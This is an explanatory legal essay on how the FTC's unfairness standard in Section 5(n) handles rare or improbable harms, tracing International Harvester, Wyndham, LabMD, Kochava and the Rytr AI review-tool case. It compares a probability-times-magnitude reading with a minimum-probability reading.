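The majority answered Bailey in footnote 52. They agreed that the ultimate question is risk, and wrote that when the Commission has no experience with a hazard, it will estimate the risk from the most probative indirect evidence it can find. But here it had 40 years of experience with hundreds of thousands of tractors, so they considered accident rates "the best available measure of risk". In their view, Bailey was using "risk" in the loose sense in which everyone is at risk of everything all the time, and the Commission could not build a workable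 rule on that sense.

I think the majority was right that one cannot do without probability.

Almost any accident is foreseeable once someone describes how it could happen, so a seller cannot use foreseeability alone to decide which of a tractor's dozens of hazards need a warning. Bailey's own test depends on what is "reasonably" expected and on "substantial" numbers of people, and applying either word requires at least a rough estimate of probability.

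But the rate of 9 in a million is an average across all tractors, including those whose drivers never opened a hot tank. Farmers like Clowes, who did so several times a day, must have run a higher risk, and they most needed the warning.

The majority did not mention the 130 farmers in footnote 52. Elsewhere they said that an unfairness case can provide every remedy a deception case can, which is a fairly good answer. If the warning had prevented 130 deaths and severe injuries, it would have cost only about $21,500 for each, so the unfairness case would have been much stronger.

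It answers Bailey's other concern, timing, less well. The Commission can stop a deceptive practice before anyone gets hurt, but Bailey feared that under an unfairness test focused on completed injuries, the Commission would often act too late or not at all.

### How much experience is enough

Twelve accidents are enough to estimate the risk reasonably well. If they happened independently and at random, the true rate of known injury accidents was probably between about 5 and 15 per million tractors (95% confidence interval). Any unreported accidents would make the total rate higher.

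A manufacturer of a new tractor would know much less. Even if the first 1,000 tractors ran for their whole working lives without an accident, the true risk could plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. The manufacturer would need about 340,000 tractors with no accidents to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below 9 in a million.

For most new products, then, the Commission would have to use the indirect evidence that the majority allowed in footnote 52. For the tractors, this could have included measurements of tank pressure, tests of how easily the fuel ignited, and surveys of how often drivers opened hot tanks. Harvester began systematic tests in the 1950s, so some of this evidence predated most of the accident record.

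The majority didn't say how strong indirect evidence must be, and they never had to rely on it. Footnote 52 is in their discussion of deception, although its reasoning about risk applies just as well to unfairness. The footnote leaves much unsettled about hazards with no accident rate, including an AI catastrophe.

### Earlier cases with fewer injuries

The majority noted that the Commission had previously acted on injuries "less numerous and less severe" than the burns in this case, and cited three examples. The oldest, the FTC's *In the Matter of Stupell Originals, Inc* (1965), concerned a toy called the Puncherino. A child wore plastic goggles with a ball attached by a rubber string, and punched the ball so that it bounced back towards the face. The eyepieces had thin vertical bars about 5/16 of an inch apart instead of glass. If the string broke, the loose end could fly between the bars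 and hit the child's eye.

The company had sold about 378,240 of these toys in two years. The Commission had evidence of three eye injuries, to two children, aged six and seven, and to a man who was showing the toy to his daughter. That is about 8 injuries per million toys, almost the same as the rate for the tractors. Yet in 1965 the Commission found the failure to warn both deceptive and unfair, without calculating a rate.

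The Commission held instead that a seller must disclose a hazard if the product is likely to break in normal use and many consumers would not notice the danger. The company admitted that the string would eventually break. The Commission required the breakage to be likely, but did not ask how often a broken string would injure an eye. This is closer to Bailey's approach than to the majority's.

Commissioner Jones dissented in part, arguing that any buyer could see the thin string and the gaps between the bars. Jones feared that every toy company would now have to list all the ways its toys might break and hurt someone. The 1984 majority had the same worry about pure omissions, and said that a case like *Stupell* would now be an unfairness case. *Stupell* is also an imperfect precedent for silence about a rare risk, because the packaging showed the goggles with a protective covering they lacked.

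The other two examples were the Philip Morris razor blades and a television advertisement for Uncle Ben's rice. In the rice case, the FTC (1977) alleged that the advertisement could influence children to get very close to food while it was cooking, or to try cooking without close supervision. Its complaint referred to "an unreasonable risk of harm" but did not allege that any child had been hurt, or estimate how likely such an injury was. Among other things, the order prohibited Uncle Ben's and its advertising agency from showing children under 12 cooking without close adult supervision.

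*Uncle Ben's* comes closer than the tractor case to treating risk alone as enough. But the company settled without admitting a violation, as respondents usually do in a consent order, so nobody contested the theory. The company also had to give up very little, since it could advertise rice without showing unsupervised children at a stove.

### A violation without an order

The FTC found that Harvester had broken the law but issued no order against it, because the company had already sent an adequate warning and had stopped making gasoline tractors in 1978 as farmers switched to diesel. Without an order, Harvester had nothing to appeal, so no court reviewed the majority's reasoning about rare harms.

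The Commission's lawyers had wanted a much broader order that would require Harvester to disclose safety hazards on all its farm equipment. The majority rejected this partly because it would be hard to define a "safety hazard" without listing every possible cause of an accident. Mathias had also worried that the company might go out of business if it had to spend $2.8 million on each of the better-known dangers, such as overturning tractors and falls. A warning about one rare hazard can be well worth its cost even though a company could not afford to warn about every such hazard.

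The decision gives good support for requiring a cheap warning about a severe hazard that the seller knows about and that has already injured people, but less for acting before the first injury. Suppose a small company had sold only 1,000 tractors with the same defect in their warnings. Each driver would face the same risk, and a $2 warning per tractor would be just as worthwhile. But the chance that anyone had been seriously hurt would be less than 1%, and the commissioners could probably not have written that there "clearly has been serious consumer injury". They would have had to decide whether 9 in a million was a significant risk, which they never did in Harvester's case.

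The Commission also did not consider whether Harvester should have stopped selling the tractors or moved the fuel tank. The complaint did not allege that the design was faulty, and the majority observed that other tank positions presumably had drawbacks too, such as greater vulnerability in a collision. The $2.8 million was the cost of warning farmers about the danger. A ban would also have deprived farmers of the use of the tractors, and the harm from the twelve accidents would have had to outweigh that loss as well.

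## Whether severity can make up for low probability

When the Commission ruled on Harvester's tractors, fuel fires had already killed or burned twelve people, so it did not have to decide whether an injury that will probably never happen can be substantial. That question became harder to avoid when the Commission began suing companies over poor data security. In its case against LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, it could not identify any patient who had suffered identity theft or physical harm.

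Some lawyers favour a sliding scale, under which a more severe harm can be less probable and still count. Others read Section 5(n) as setting a probability floor, a minimum likelihood required however severe the harm. The FTC has endorsed a sliding scale, and a federal appeals court has provisionally rejected it.

### Three readings of the injury clause

Under Section 5(n), a practice must cause substantial injury or be likely to cause it. Let *p* be the probability that a practice injures consumers, and *h* the size of the injury if it happens. Let *K* be the smallest harm that counts as substantial and *f* the lowest probability that counts as likely. Finally, let *B* be the benefits of the practice, including the money saved by not preventing the harm. There are at least three ways to read the test:

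- pure product: the injury qualifies if *p* × *h* > *K*;
- probability floor: the injury qualifies if *p* ≥ *f* and *h* > *K*;
- floor followed by weighing: the injury qualifies if *p* ≥ *f* and *h* > *K*, and the practice is unfair only if *p* × *h* > *B*.

The simplest sliding scale multiplies a harm's probability by its size. If one harm qualifies, another ten times as large qualifies at one-tenth the probability. Under a probability floor, the Commission judges probability and size separately, and a harm that is too unlikely fails however large it is.

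The pure product and the bare floor are rules about the injury clause alone, and Congress requires the Commission to weigh benefits however that clause is read. Someone who expects the Commission to discount a harm by its probability during that weighing can accept a low floor, just high enough to exclude speculation, but anyone relying on the floor alone to deal with improbable harms will want a high one.

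Suppose *K* is $1 million. One practice has a 60% chance of doing $2 million of harm, and another has a 1% chance of doing $200 million. Their expected harms are $1.2 million and $2 million, so both qualify under the pure product. With a probability floor of 50%, only the first qualifies. With a floor of 0.5%, both qualify. If each also has benefits worth $1.5 million, only the second is unfair.

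It also matters whether *p* is the chance that a practice hurts a particular customer or the chance that it hurts anyone. A serious injury had about a 9 in a million chance of happening with any one Harvester tractor, but was almost certain across all of them. Congress wrote of an "act or practice" that is likely to injure "consumers", which suggests that *p* is the chance that the practice hurts anyone.

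If *p* is the probability that at least one person is harmed, a minimum for *p* is less strict than it sounds. At the tractors' accident rate, a company would have to sell only about 79,000 of them before a serious injury became more likely than not. But if a risk is shared, so that one event would harm everyone exposed, *p* stays the same however many people the company exposes.

### Probability and size in Wyndham

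The clearest judicial support for considering the probability and size of harm together is in the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). Hackers broke into the hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and took card details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let its hotels store card numbers in readable text, that it used no firewall at critical points in its network, and that at least one hotel's system used "micros" as both user name and password. It also alleged at least $10.6 million in fraud, or about $17 per customer.

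Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the unfairness claim, arguing in part that it had no fair notice of what security the law required. Judge Ambro, writing for the court, replied that Section 5(n) calls for a cost-benefit analysis and that a company can work out roughly what that involves. The factors include "the probability and expected size of reasonably unavoidable harms to consumers" at a given level of security, and what stronger security would cost those consumers. Ambro accepted that some cases would be close, but said Wyndham should have realised, at least after the second attack, that a court might find its security inadequate.

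Ambro's factors resemble a famous formula from negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand called the probability of an accident *P*, the resulting loss *L*, and the burden of precautions *B*, and reasoned that an owner is negligent if

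*B* < *P* × *L*

If a day's watch costs $10 and prevents a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $25,000 barge, the owner should pay for the watch, because the expected loss is $25. Hand set no minimum for *P*, so even a one-in-a-million chance can justify a precaution if the loss is large enough or the precaution cheap enough.

Hand's formula compares the expected loss with the cost of preventing it, so an expected loss of $25 was enough in the example. Under the unfairness test in Section 5(n), the Commission must also show that the injury is substantial, whatever it costs to prevent.

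The other difference is that a negligence plaintiff must already have suffered harm. The barge in Hand's case had already sunk. Courts applying his formula therefore never had to screen out claims about accidents that might never happen. The Commission can act before anyone gets hurt, and the word "likely" is the only part of the injury clause that limits how early it can do so. That is a good reason not to apply Hand's formula to Section 5(n) without requiring some minimum probability of harm.

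*Wyndham* is a published decision, so federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware must follow it. But its passage on probability answered Wyndham's argument about fair notice. Judge Ambro listed the probability and size of the injury among the relevant factors, but he did not say that anyone should multiply them, or how improbable an injury could be and still qualify. He also treated all of Section 5(n) as one cost-benefit analysis, which is about as consistent with requiring a minimum probability before weighing as with simply multiplying probability by size.

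The court also did not have to consider an improbable injury, because the Commission had alleged millions of dollars in actual fraud. Elsewhere in the opinion, however, Ambro wrote that conduct can be unfair before any injury occurs. The court did not decide whether Wyndham's security failed the test.

### The conflict in LabMD

LabMD's billing manager had installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and video files, on a work computer and had shared a folder with other users. Between July 2007 and May 2008, that folder held a file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 9,300 patients. Two to five million people were logged in to the network at any time. Yet the only outsider known to have downloaded the file was Tiversa, a data security company that then tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa reported the exposure to the FTC.

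Michael Chappell, the administrative law judge, dismissed the case in 2015. The law firm Epstein Becker Green quotes his view that "likely" means probable and "does not mean that something is merely possible." The Commission's lawyers argued that victims of identity theft may not know they are victims. Chappell replied that this did not explain why a long investigation had failed to find even one. The FTC reported that he also rejected the lawyers' argument that all the patients in LabMD's records, more than 750,000 people, were likely to suffer injury because the company's network was at risk of a future breach.

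The commissioners reversed the decision by three votes to none in July 2016. They held that a "significant risk" of injury was enough, and that a practice with a low chance of hurting anyone may still be unfair if the harm it threatens is big enough. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision*, they called *International Harvester*, the tractor case, "the quintessential unfairness case" and took it to show that a company can act unfairly by failing to warn of a risk below .001 percent if the result may be death or disfigurement. They also cited the passage on probability and size in *Wyndham*.

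*International Harvester* is weaker support than the commissioners suggested. The .001 percent figure was the injury rate per tractor, and the injuries had already happened. Because Harvester's silence had *caused* substantial injury, the Commission didn't have to decide what "likely" means. A better precedent would involve a practice that would probably never hurt anyone.

The 9,300 patients in LabMD's file were also closer to sharing a single risk. All of them were safe unless a thief found the file, in which case many could have become victims together.

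The commissioners did not need a sliding scale to decide the case. They found that the FTC's lawyers had proved that both the likelihood and the magnitude of the potential harm were high. They also held that disclosing medical information was a substantial injury in itself, whether or not anyone misused it. Neither conclusion depended on their remark about low likelihood, so a later Commission could easily set that remark aside.

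### Judging the risk before or after the fact

Part of the disagreement was about when to measure the probability. The commissioners thought that Chappell should have judged it as of the time of the practice, because the purpose of acting early is to prevent harm. Otherwise a careless company could escape liability just because it was lucky.

In *FTC Holds Medical Laboratory Liable for Allegedly Unfair Data Security Practices*, the law firm Ropes & Gray (2016) objected that the commissioners had asked whether LabMD's practice "was likely" to cause injury, when Congress wrote Section 5(n) in the present tense to cover a practice that "is likely" to do so.

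The date at which the risk is measured can change the result a great deal. Suppose there was a 10% chance in 2008 that a thief had taken the file, and a 90% chance that any such theft would have come to light over the next eight years. If nothing had come to light by 2016, the chance that a thief had it would have fallen to about 1%. Two people could agree on all the evidence and still differ by a factor of about nine because one measured the risk in 2008 and the other in 2016.

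The commissioners have the better argument about when to assess the risk. If they had to wait to see whether anyone got hurt, "likely to cause" would add little to "causes". But a risk can be real at the time of the practice and still be small, so assessing it as of that time doesn't settle how probable the harm must be.

### The Eleventh Circuit's two rulings

LabMD, by then out of business and with less than $5,000 in cash, asked the Eleventh Circuit to suspend the Commission's order during its appeal. The court agreed in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016). The dictionaries that the Commission had cited defined "likely" as "probable" or "reasonably expected", and the court thought these definitions gave the Commission a reasonable basis for rejecting LabMD's argument that harm must be *highly* probable. But the court did not read "likely" to "include something that has a low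 likelihood", and it considered that reading unreasonable.

This is the most direct judicial statement in favour of a probability floor, though the judges gave no figure for it. "Probable" usually means more likely than not, while people might reasonably expect something somewhat less likely. Neither phrase would normally describe a 1% risk.

The ruling has limited weight as precedent. To suspend the order, the judges only had to find that LabMD had raised a "serious legal question", that complying would cause it irreparable harm, and that a delay would hurt nobody else. They also left the opinion unpublished, so later judges may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

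The Eleventh Circuit ended the case in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018) without returning to the meaning of "likely". Judge Tjoflat assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's poor security was unfair. The court still threw out the order because the Commission had told LabMD to run a reasonable security programme without identifying any specific act it had to stop. The decision is binding in Alabama, Florida and Georgia on how precise an order must be, but not on how probable an injury must be.

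The commissioners had not named a source for their standard, but Tjoflat thought it was clearly the law of negligence. That makes Hand's formula relevant to unfairness cases, although Tjoflat did not mention the formula. This is modest support for combining the probability of harm with its size, since the court only assumed that the Commission was right to borrow from negligence law.

### What the wording supports

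The Commission's main textual argument is based on the statute's history. According to Hogan Lovells' *FTC Unanimously Overturns Dismissal of LabMD Security Practices Case*, the commissioners believed that Congress had approved the 1980 Statement's account of substantial injury, in which the Commission considered likelihood together with severity. If Congress adopted that account in 1994, "likely to cause substantial injury" could be shorthand for "a significant risk of concrete harm".

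This is plausible, but footnote 12 doesn't establish a sliding scale, because it doesn't mention severity. People often consider severity when they call a risk significant, and many would call a 1% chance of death significant but not a 1% chance of a bruise. But a reader who thinks a significant risk is just one whose probability is not very small can accept the footnote and still insist on a minimum probability, however severe the harm.

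A stronger argument for a minimum probability comes from a different statute. In 1999 Congress told several agencies, including the FTC, to set security standards for financial companies, requiring protection against unauthorised access that "could result in substantial harm or inconvenience" to a customer. The Third Circuit emphasised the word "could" and observed that this law relaxed some of the requirements of Section 5(n). Congress therefore knew how to cover merely possible harms when it wanted to. The comparison doesn't show how much more probability "likely" requires than "could", and "significant risk" might fall somewhere between them.

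Ropes & Gray also argued that a sliding scale makes part of the test redundant. The Commission already considers the size of a harm when it weighs the harm against the benefits, so it has no reason to do so when it decides whether injury is likely.

This objection seems overstated. A threshold can exclude small expected harms, and the weighing can then exclude larger ones that are outweighed by benefits. An expected harm of $10 million would exceed a $1 million threshold but still be outweighed by $20 million in benefits. Using only the product of probability and magnitude does, however, make the word "likely" redundant, because any probability above zero would be enough if the harm were large enough.

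Berin Szoka of TechFreedom, an advocacy group, warned that if "likely" means "possible", any company that collects personal data could be breaking the law, because no security system is invulnerable. Weighing benefits would protect many of these companies, since a company with good security would have little left worth fixing. But a company that has to prove its precautions were adequate may already have spent years in litigation, as LabMD did. LabMD blamed those costs for its closure.

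### Whether a risk is itself an injury

If exposing people to a risk is itself an injury, the harm they fear need not be "likely", because the practice *causes* an injury as soon as it exposes them, even if that harm never occurs.

The wording of footnote 12 gives this idea some support. The FTC wrote there that an injury may be substantial "if it raises a significant risk of concrete harm". Taken literally, this means that the injury comes first and the concrete harm may or may not follow. The Commission's lawyers made a version of this argument against LabMD.

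The commissioners accepted the sliding scale, but according to Ropes & Gray, they would not treat every practice that creates a significant risk of concrete harm as causing a substantial injury in itself. They used the footnote's language to explain when an injury is likely.

They were probably right. If a risk of harm were itself an injury, almost every practice that was likely to cause injury would already be causing one, and Congress would have had little reason to write "or is likely to cause". The phrase would mostly cover practices that are likely to create a risk. The commissioners of 1980 probably worded the footnote loosely, writing "injury" where they meant a practice that threatens one.

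The point matters most for unlikely disasters. If a company exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million chance of death, the exposure is certain. The rejected theory would count that exposure as the injury, so the case would meet any minimum probability requirement. On the commissioners' view, the Commission still has to show that the deaths are likely enough.

### After Loper Bright

When the Eleventh Circuit suspended the order in 2016, it applied *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading on their own.

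This weakens the Commission's position on "likely". The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that interpretations courts had already upheld under *Chevron* remain in effect, but the Eleventh Circuit had not upheld this one. It doubted the Commission's reading even when it had to defer to any reasonable one. A court that read the dictionaries the same way today would have less reason to side with the Commission.

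*Wyndham* has lost no authority, however. The hotel company had insisted that the courts interpret Section 5 for themselves, and the Third Circuit did so. The court's account of the cost-benefit analysis, written by Judge Ambro, therefore did not depend on deference to the FTC.

The Commission can still argue that Congress meant to leave this question to it. The Sling's *The Loper-Bright Trap for the FTC* quotes the Supreme Court's acknowledgement that a statute, best read, may be one that "delegates discretionary authority to an agency". Congress deliberately left "unfair" for the Commission to develop. But Section 5(n) begins by stating when the Commission has "no authority", and it would be odd for Congress to limit an agency's power and then let the agency decide where the limit lies. The argument is stronger for "substantial", which is plainly a matter of degree, than for "likely".

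Courts may also give an agency's experience some respect under the older *Skidmore* doctrine, without deferring to the agency. According to JD Supra's *The Chevron Decision Will Create Some Challenges for FTC Law Enforcement*, *Loper Bright* will probably matter most where the Commission expands the concept of unfairness, and little in ordinary deception cases. A claim based on a severe but improbable injury would be such an expansion.

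Two of the Commission's defeats since *Loper Bright* show that judges are willing to read the FTC Act for themselves, but neither depended on how probable an injury must be. In August 2024 a federal judge in Texas set aside the Commission's rule against noncompete agreements (National Law Review, *Loper Bright Dealt a Blow to the FTC's Noncompete Rule*). Another court dismissed claims against Grand Canyon University because the Commission's authority over nonprofit organisations was too narrow (JD Supra, *Federal Court Narrowly Construes FTC*).

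The Commission has had more success in Idaho, where a federal trial judge accepted "significant risk" as enough in its case against the data seller Kochava. *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* criticises the ruling, which does not bind other courts.

The commentary site Casemine describes a later Eleventh Circuit ruling, in a case that included claims about "Fuel Only" advertising, as correcting some of the court's language on unfairness in *LabMD*. The 2018 *LabMD* opinion stated broadly that a practice must violate an established legal policy as well as cause substantial injury. That requirement is separate from likelihood, so narrowing it would not by itself restore the sliding scale.

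In the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts called Section 5's ban on unfair or deceptive practices "startlingly abstract". Justice Gorsuch went further and appeared to question whether Congress may give an agency so much power at all. Neither remark was necessary to the decision, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Justices Roberts and Gorsuch Cast Doubt on the FTC's UDAP Rulemaking Authority* (2026). The article also cites law professor Jeff Sovern's reply that Congress did give the Commission guidance on unfairness, in Section 5(n).

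That reply is more convincing if Section 5(n) really restrains the Commission. If the test only multiplied probability by magnitude, the Commission could reach almost any activity by describing a bad enough outcome, and a judge who shared Gorsuch's concerns would have reason to prefer a minimum probability.

The wording and the rulings favour requiring a minimum probability of harm, then weighing costs and benefits. This reading gives effect to the word "likely" and lets severity count in the weighing, where Ambro put it. The level of the minimum is much less certain. The Eleventh Circuit's language suggests a probability near even odds, while "significant risk" could mean a few percent or less.

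### The three readings applied

The tractors satisfy the test under all three readings if *p* is the chance that the practice injures anyone. They would fall below a minimum probability only if a court used each tractor's risk of 9 in a million, as the commissioners seemed to do in *LabMD* when they cited the tractor case as an example of low probability.

The LabMD file is harder to classify because nobody measured the chance of a theft. Suppose a thief who found the file would have cost each of the 9,300 patients $1,000, or $9.3 million in total. The expected harm would be $4.65 million if the chance of a theft was 50%, but only $93,000 if it was 1%. LabMD estimated that complying with the Commission's order would cost more than $250,000, a figure the Commission disputed. If good security had cost $250,000 at the time and removed the whole risk, it would have been worth buying if the chance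 of a theft was above about 2.7%.

A product with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people all at once has an expected harm of one death. If a second product instead exposed each of those people to an independent one-in-a-million risk of death, the expected harm would be the same, but there would be about a 63% chance that at least one person would die. Only the second product would meet a 50% floor on the probability that anyone dies.

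This uncomfortable result is the best argument for the pure product. Each person faces the same danger in both cases, and most people would think a million simultaneous deaths at least as bad as a million separate ones. A defender of the floor can reply that an agency could check the separate risks against experience, while a one-in-a-million estimate for a single event would rest almost entirely on a model or someone's judgment.

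The table assumes that *p* is the chance that the practice hurts anyone, and that one expected death counts as substantial.

| Case | Pure product | Floor at "probable" | Low floor, then weighing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractors: injuries almost certain, twelve known injury accidents | Passes | Passes | Passes, and unfair because a warning was cheap for the harm it could prevent |
| LabMD file: unknown chance of harm to up to 9,300 patients | Passes if the chance of theft was high enough to make the expected harm substantial | Fails on Chappell's findings, passes on the commissioners' | Passes if theft was a significant risk, and unfair if security cost less than the expected harm |
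| One-in-a-million chance of a million deaths | Passes, with one expected death | Fails | Fails before any weighing, unless the floor is one in a million or lower |

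## When a risk is significant, concrete or merely speculative

The Commission has to show that a particular risk is above the minimum probability, wherever that minimum lies. Opponents may reply that the risk is insignificant, that the harm is not concrete, or that the whole claim is speculative. The Commission needs different evidence to answer each objection.

In footnote 12, "significant" describes the risk, meaning how probable a harm is and, for anyone who accepts a sliding scale, how severe. "Concrete" describes the harm. A burn or an emptied bank account is concrete, while a vague sense of unease is not. "Speculative" comes from the sentence that the footnote qualifies and is best understood as describing the evidence. A harm is speculative if nobody has good grounds for saying that it is likely, or even possible.

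A harm can be concrete but improbable. A house fire is a concrete harm, but if a heater has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing one, few owners would call the risk significant. An alleged harm can also be severe but speculative. Suppose someone says that a new sweetener causes fatal liver failure, but has no study, no patient and no account of how it might happen. The severity of the alleged disease doesn't make the claim less speculative.

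A risk can be poorly supported by evidence without being small. Suppose engineers test 10,000 batteries and 100 catch fire. The true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. A critic then guesses that an untested battery also has a 1% failure rate. Another critic could guess 1 in 100,000, which would make the expected harm a thousand times smaller. The untested battery may be more dangerous than the tested one, but the Commission could not prove it.

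Section 5(n) does not contain the words "significant," "concrete" or "speculative," so they matter mainly as a guide to what "likely" and "substantial" require. Two recent cases, one about location data and one about an AI writing tool, show how much evidence is needed to meet those requirements.

### Why the first Kochava complaint failed

Kochava bought location data that mobile apps had collected and resold it. The data recorded the locations of about 35 million phones each day, at intervals of roughly fifteen minutes. Each location came with the phone's advertising ID, a string of characters that stays the same unless the owner resets it.

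The FTC sued in August 2022, after using a free sample of the data to identify a phone that had visited a women's reproductive health clinic and spent its nights at a particular house. The Commission alleged two injuries: buyers could use the data to find people and expose them to stigma, discrimination or violence, and the sale itself invaded people's privacy.

Judge Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho dismissed the complaint in May 2023. Winmill accepted in the *Memorandum Decision and Order* that a company could substantially injure people by exposing them to a significant risk of concrete harm from others. But the Commission, Winmill wrote, "has not attached any degree of probability to those risks." A footnote lists nineteen phrases from the complaint, such as "could be used" and "it is possible". The Commission asked Winmill to infer that injury was probable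 because the information was sensitive, but Winmill declined because a buyer would have to take further steps to connect a phone to a named person.

The Commission had given the court no facts from which to judge how large the risk of violence was. Winmill did not find that the risk was small, and nobody doubted that violence is a concrete harm. In 2017, a federal court in California had also dismissed an unfairness claim against the technology company D-Link for lack of facts, because the Commission had alleged only that weak security might let hackers in.

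The privacy theory also depended partly on what buyers were likely to do, even though the alleged injury occurs as soon as Kochava sells the data. Winmill reasoned that a person loses no privacy if no buyer ever links the data to them. He agreed that an invasion of privacy can be a substantial injury, but thought this one was not severe enough. A phone at a cancer clinic may belong to a patient, a patient's friend or a pharmacist. Anyone can also lawfully watch a person walk down the street or look up a home address. And the Commission had not indicated how many people were affected.

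### Why the amended complaint survived

The Commission's new complaint of June 2023 filled both gaps. It described other Kochava products, including profiles of more than 300 million people with up to 300 pieces of information each, and records of what people did in over 275,000 apps. According to the Commission, a customer could combine these with the location data to learn a woman's name, her address and whether her phone had an app for cancer symptoms, without an outside source. Kochava strongly disputed this, but a judge must assume at this stage that the allegations are true.

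The Commission also gave real examples of people harmed after others obtained their location or app data. None involved Kochava's data, but in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), Winmill wrote that this objection "misses the point", because harm from similar data supported the claim that Kochava's sales were likely to cause harm too. The majority in the tractor case had been willing to consider similar indirect evidence for hazards with no track record.

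Examples show that a harm can happen, but not how often. Kochava's location data covered 125 million phones a month. If ten of their owners a year were attacked or blackmailed because of it, each owner's annual risk would be about 1 in 12.5 million, far below the risk from one of Harvester's tractors, but the chance that somebody would be hurt would be close to 100%. Winmill did not estimate either probability. If a few examples are enough to show that injury is likely, that is another reason to read "likely" as referring to the chance that the practice injures anyone.

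The Commission's privacy theory also survived. The Commission now alleged that Kochava sold its own conclusions about people along with the raw data. Someone who uses a cancer treatment app every day, for example, probably has cancer. Winmill called the intrusion substantial "both in quantity and quality" and quoted the first half of footnote 12, which concerns small harm to a large number of people.

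Winmill used "likely" and "significant risk" almost interchangeably, which helps the Commission because "significant" is the easier standard to meet. He also wrote that a company can "cause" substantial injury merely by creating a significant risk, whereas the commissioners in *LabMD* had avoided treating every such risk as an injury in itself. The difference did not affect the result, because Winmill still required facts showing that the risk was significant.

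The ruling concerned only whether the claim was plausible enough to proceed. Winmill quoted the Supreme Court's statement that this stage involves no "probability requirement". That phrase refers to the probability that the Commission can prove its allegations, not the probability under Section 5(n) that the practice will hurt people.

### How the Kochava case ended

In July 2024 the Commission amended its complaint again to add a Kochava subsidiary that had taken over the data business. Kochava asked the judge a third time to dismiss the case, arguing that Section 5(n) covers only tangible injuries. It cited a passage in the 1993 Senate report that says emotional impact and "more subjective types of harm" are not enough on their own. Judge Winmill rejected the argument in his *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2025) and let the case proceed, holding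 that an injury can be intangible without being subjective. A court can establish what a company disclosed about someone without asking how that person felt.

Kochava also argued that *Loper Bright* had changed the law. Winmill replied that the earlier rulings had not deferred to the Commission's reading of the statute, so they still stood.

The parties settled before trial, so no court had to decide how likely the harm was or whether the Commission's examples proved it. In the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed on 4 May, Kochava and its subsidiary agreed not to sell location data associated with places such as medical facilities, religious organisations and shelters for survivors of domestic violence. They may share such data only to provide a service that a consumer has directly requested and consented to. The companies neither admitted nor denied the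 allegations. The commissioners approved the settlement by two votes to none, according to PPC Land's *FTC closes Kochava location data case with strict consent rules* (2026).

### The complaint against Rytr

Kochava's customers already had the data they might misuse, whereas Rytr's customers had an AI tool that wrote text for them. For $29 a month, subscribers could generate unlimited emails, blog posts, story plots and other writing. Until 2024 they could also generate product reviews. When one user typed "this product" and "dog shampoo", Rytr produced a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat.

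The FTC's *Complaint*, published in September 2024, alleged that the reviews Rytr generated would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them, because Rytr had invented the details. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services, and another generated over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. The Commission concluded that the review feature's "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Shoppers would then waste money, and honest businesses would lose sales.

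The Commission voted three to two to charge Rytr with unfairness, and with deception for giving others the means to deceive. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews.

### The two dissents

Holyoak (2024) made the main objection to the unfairness charge in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, pointing out that the Commission had not alleged that anyone had posted even one of the reviews. "Unfairness requires proof—not speculation—of harm," Holyoak wrote, citing the 1980 Statement's passage on speculative harms.

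Holyoak also thought the majority had ignored the tool's benefits. An honest customer might use a draft to save time or to think of something worth mentioning. A dog owner who read in a draft that the shampoo reduced shedding might remember that the dog was shedding more, and correct the review. Rytr gave users up to three versions to compare, which suggests it expected them to read the drafts before posting.

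The other dissent addressed the deception charge. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that the majority's theory would also condemn the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since someone could use any of them to write a false review. Ferguson compared the tool to the video recorders in the 1984 copyright case *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, in which the Supreme Court refused to hold the manufacturer liable for illegal copying because the recorders had substantial lawful uses. Ferguson would have held the supplier of such a product liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. Ferguson might have supported the complaint if Rytr's tool had no legitimate use.

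Ferguson also made a broader argument about AI. Some people warned that it might threaten human civilisation and others made extravagant promises, but he thought neither side understood the technology's potential, and he considered that ignorance "a reason to stay our hand." This fits the statute's burden of proof, because the Commission has to show that injury is likely. But not knowing the size of a risk is weak grounds for confidence that it is either small or large.

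### The Commission reverses itself

The Commission made the settlement final on 16 December 2024, but the dissenters' view prevailed a year later. By then Ferguson was chairman, and the White House had told the agency in a July 2025 plan to look for past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* dates the reversal to 22 December 2025. The FTC announced that the commissioners had voted 2–0 for it.

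In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC found that the complaint lacked facts showing that Rytr's tool caused or was likely to cause "any injury to consumers, much less substantial injury". It also found no evidence for the claim that the tool had little or no legitimate use. On deception, it wrote that Rytr had not supplied deceptive marketing material or an inherently deceptive product, and that nothing showed Rytr knew subscribers were breaking the law. Rytr consented to the reversal, so no party before the Commission had a reason to defend the original order.

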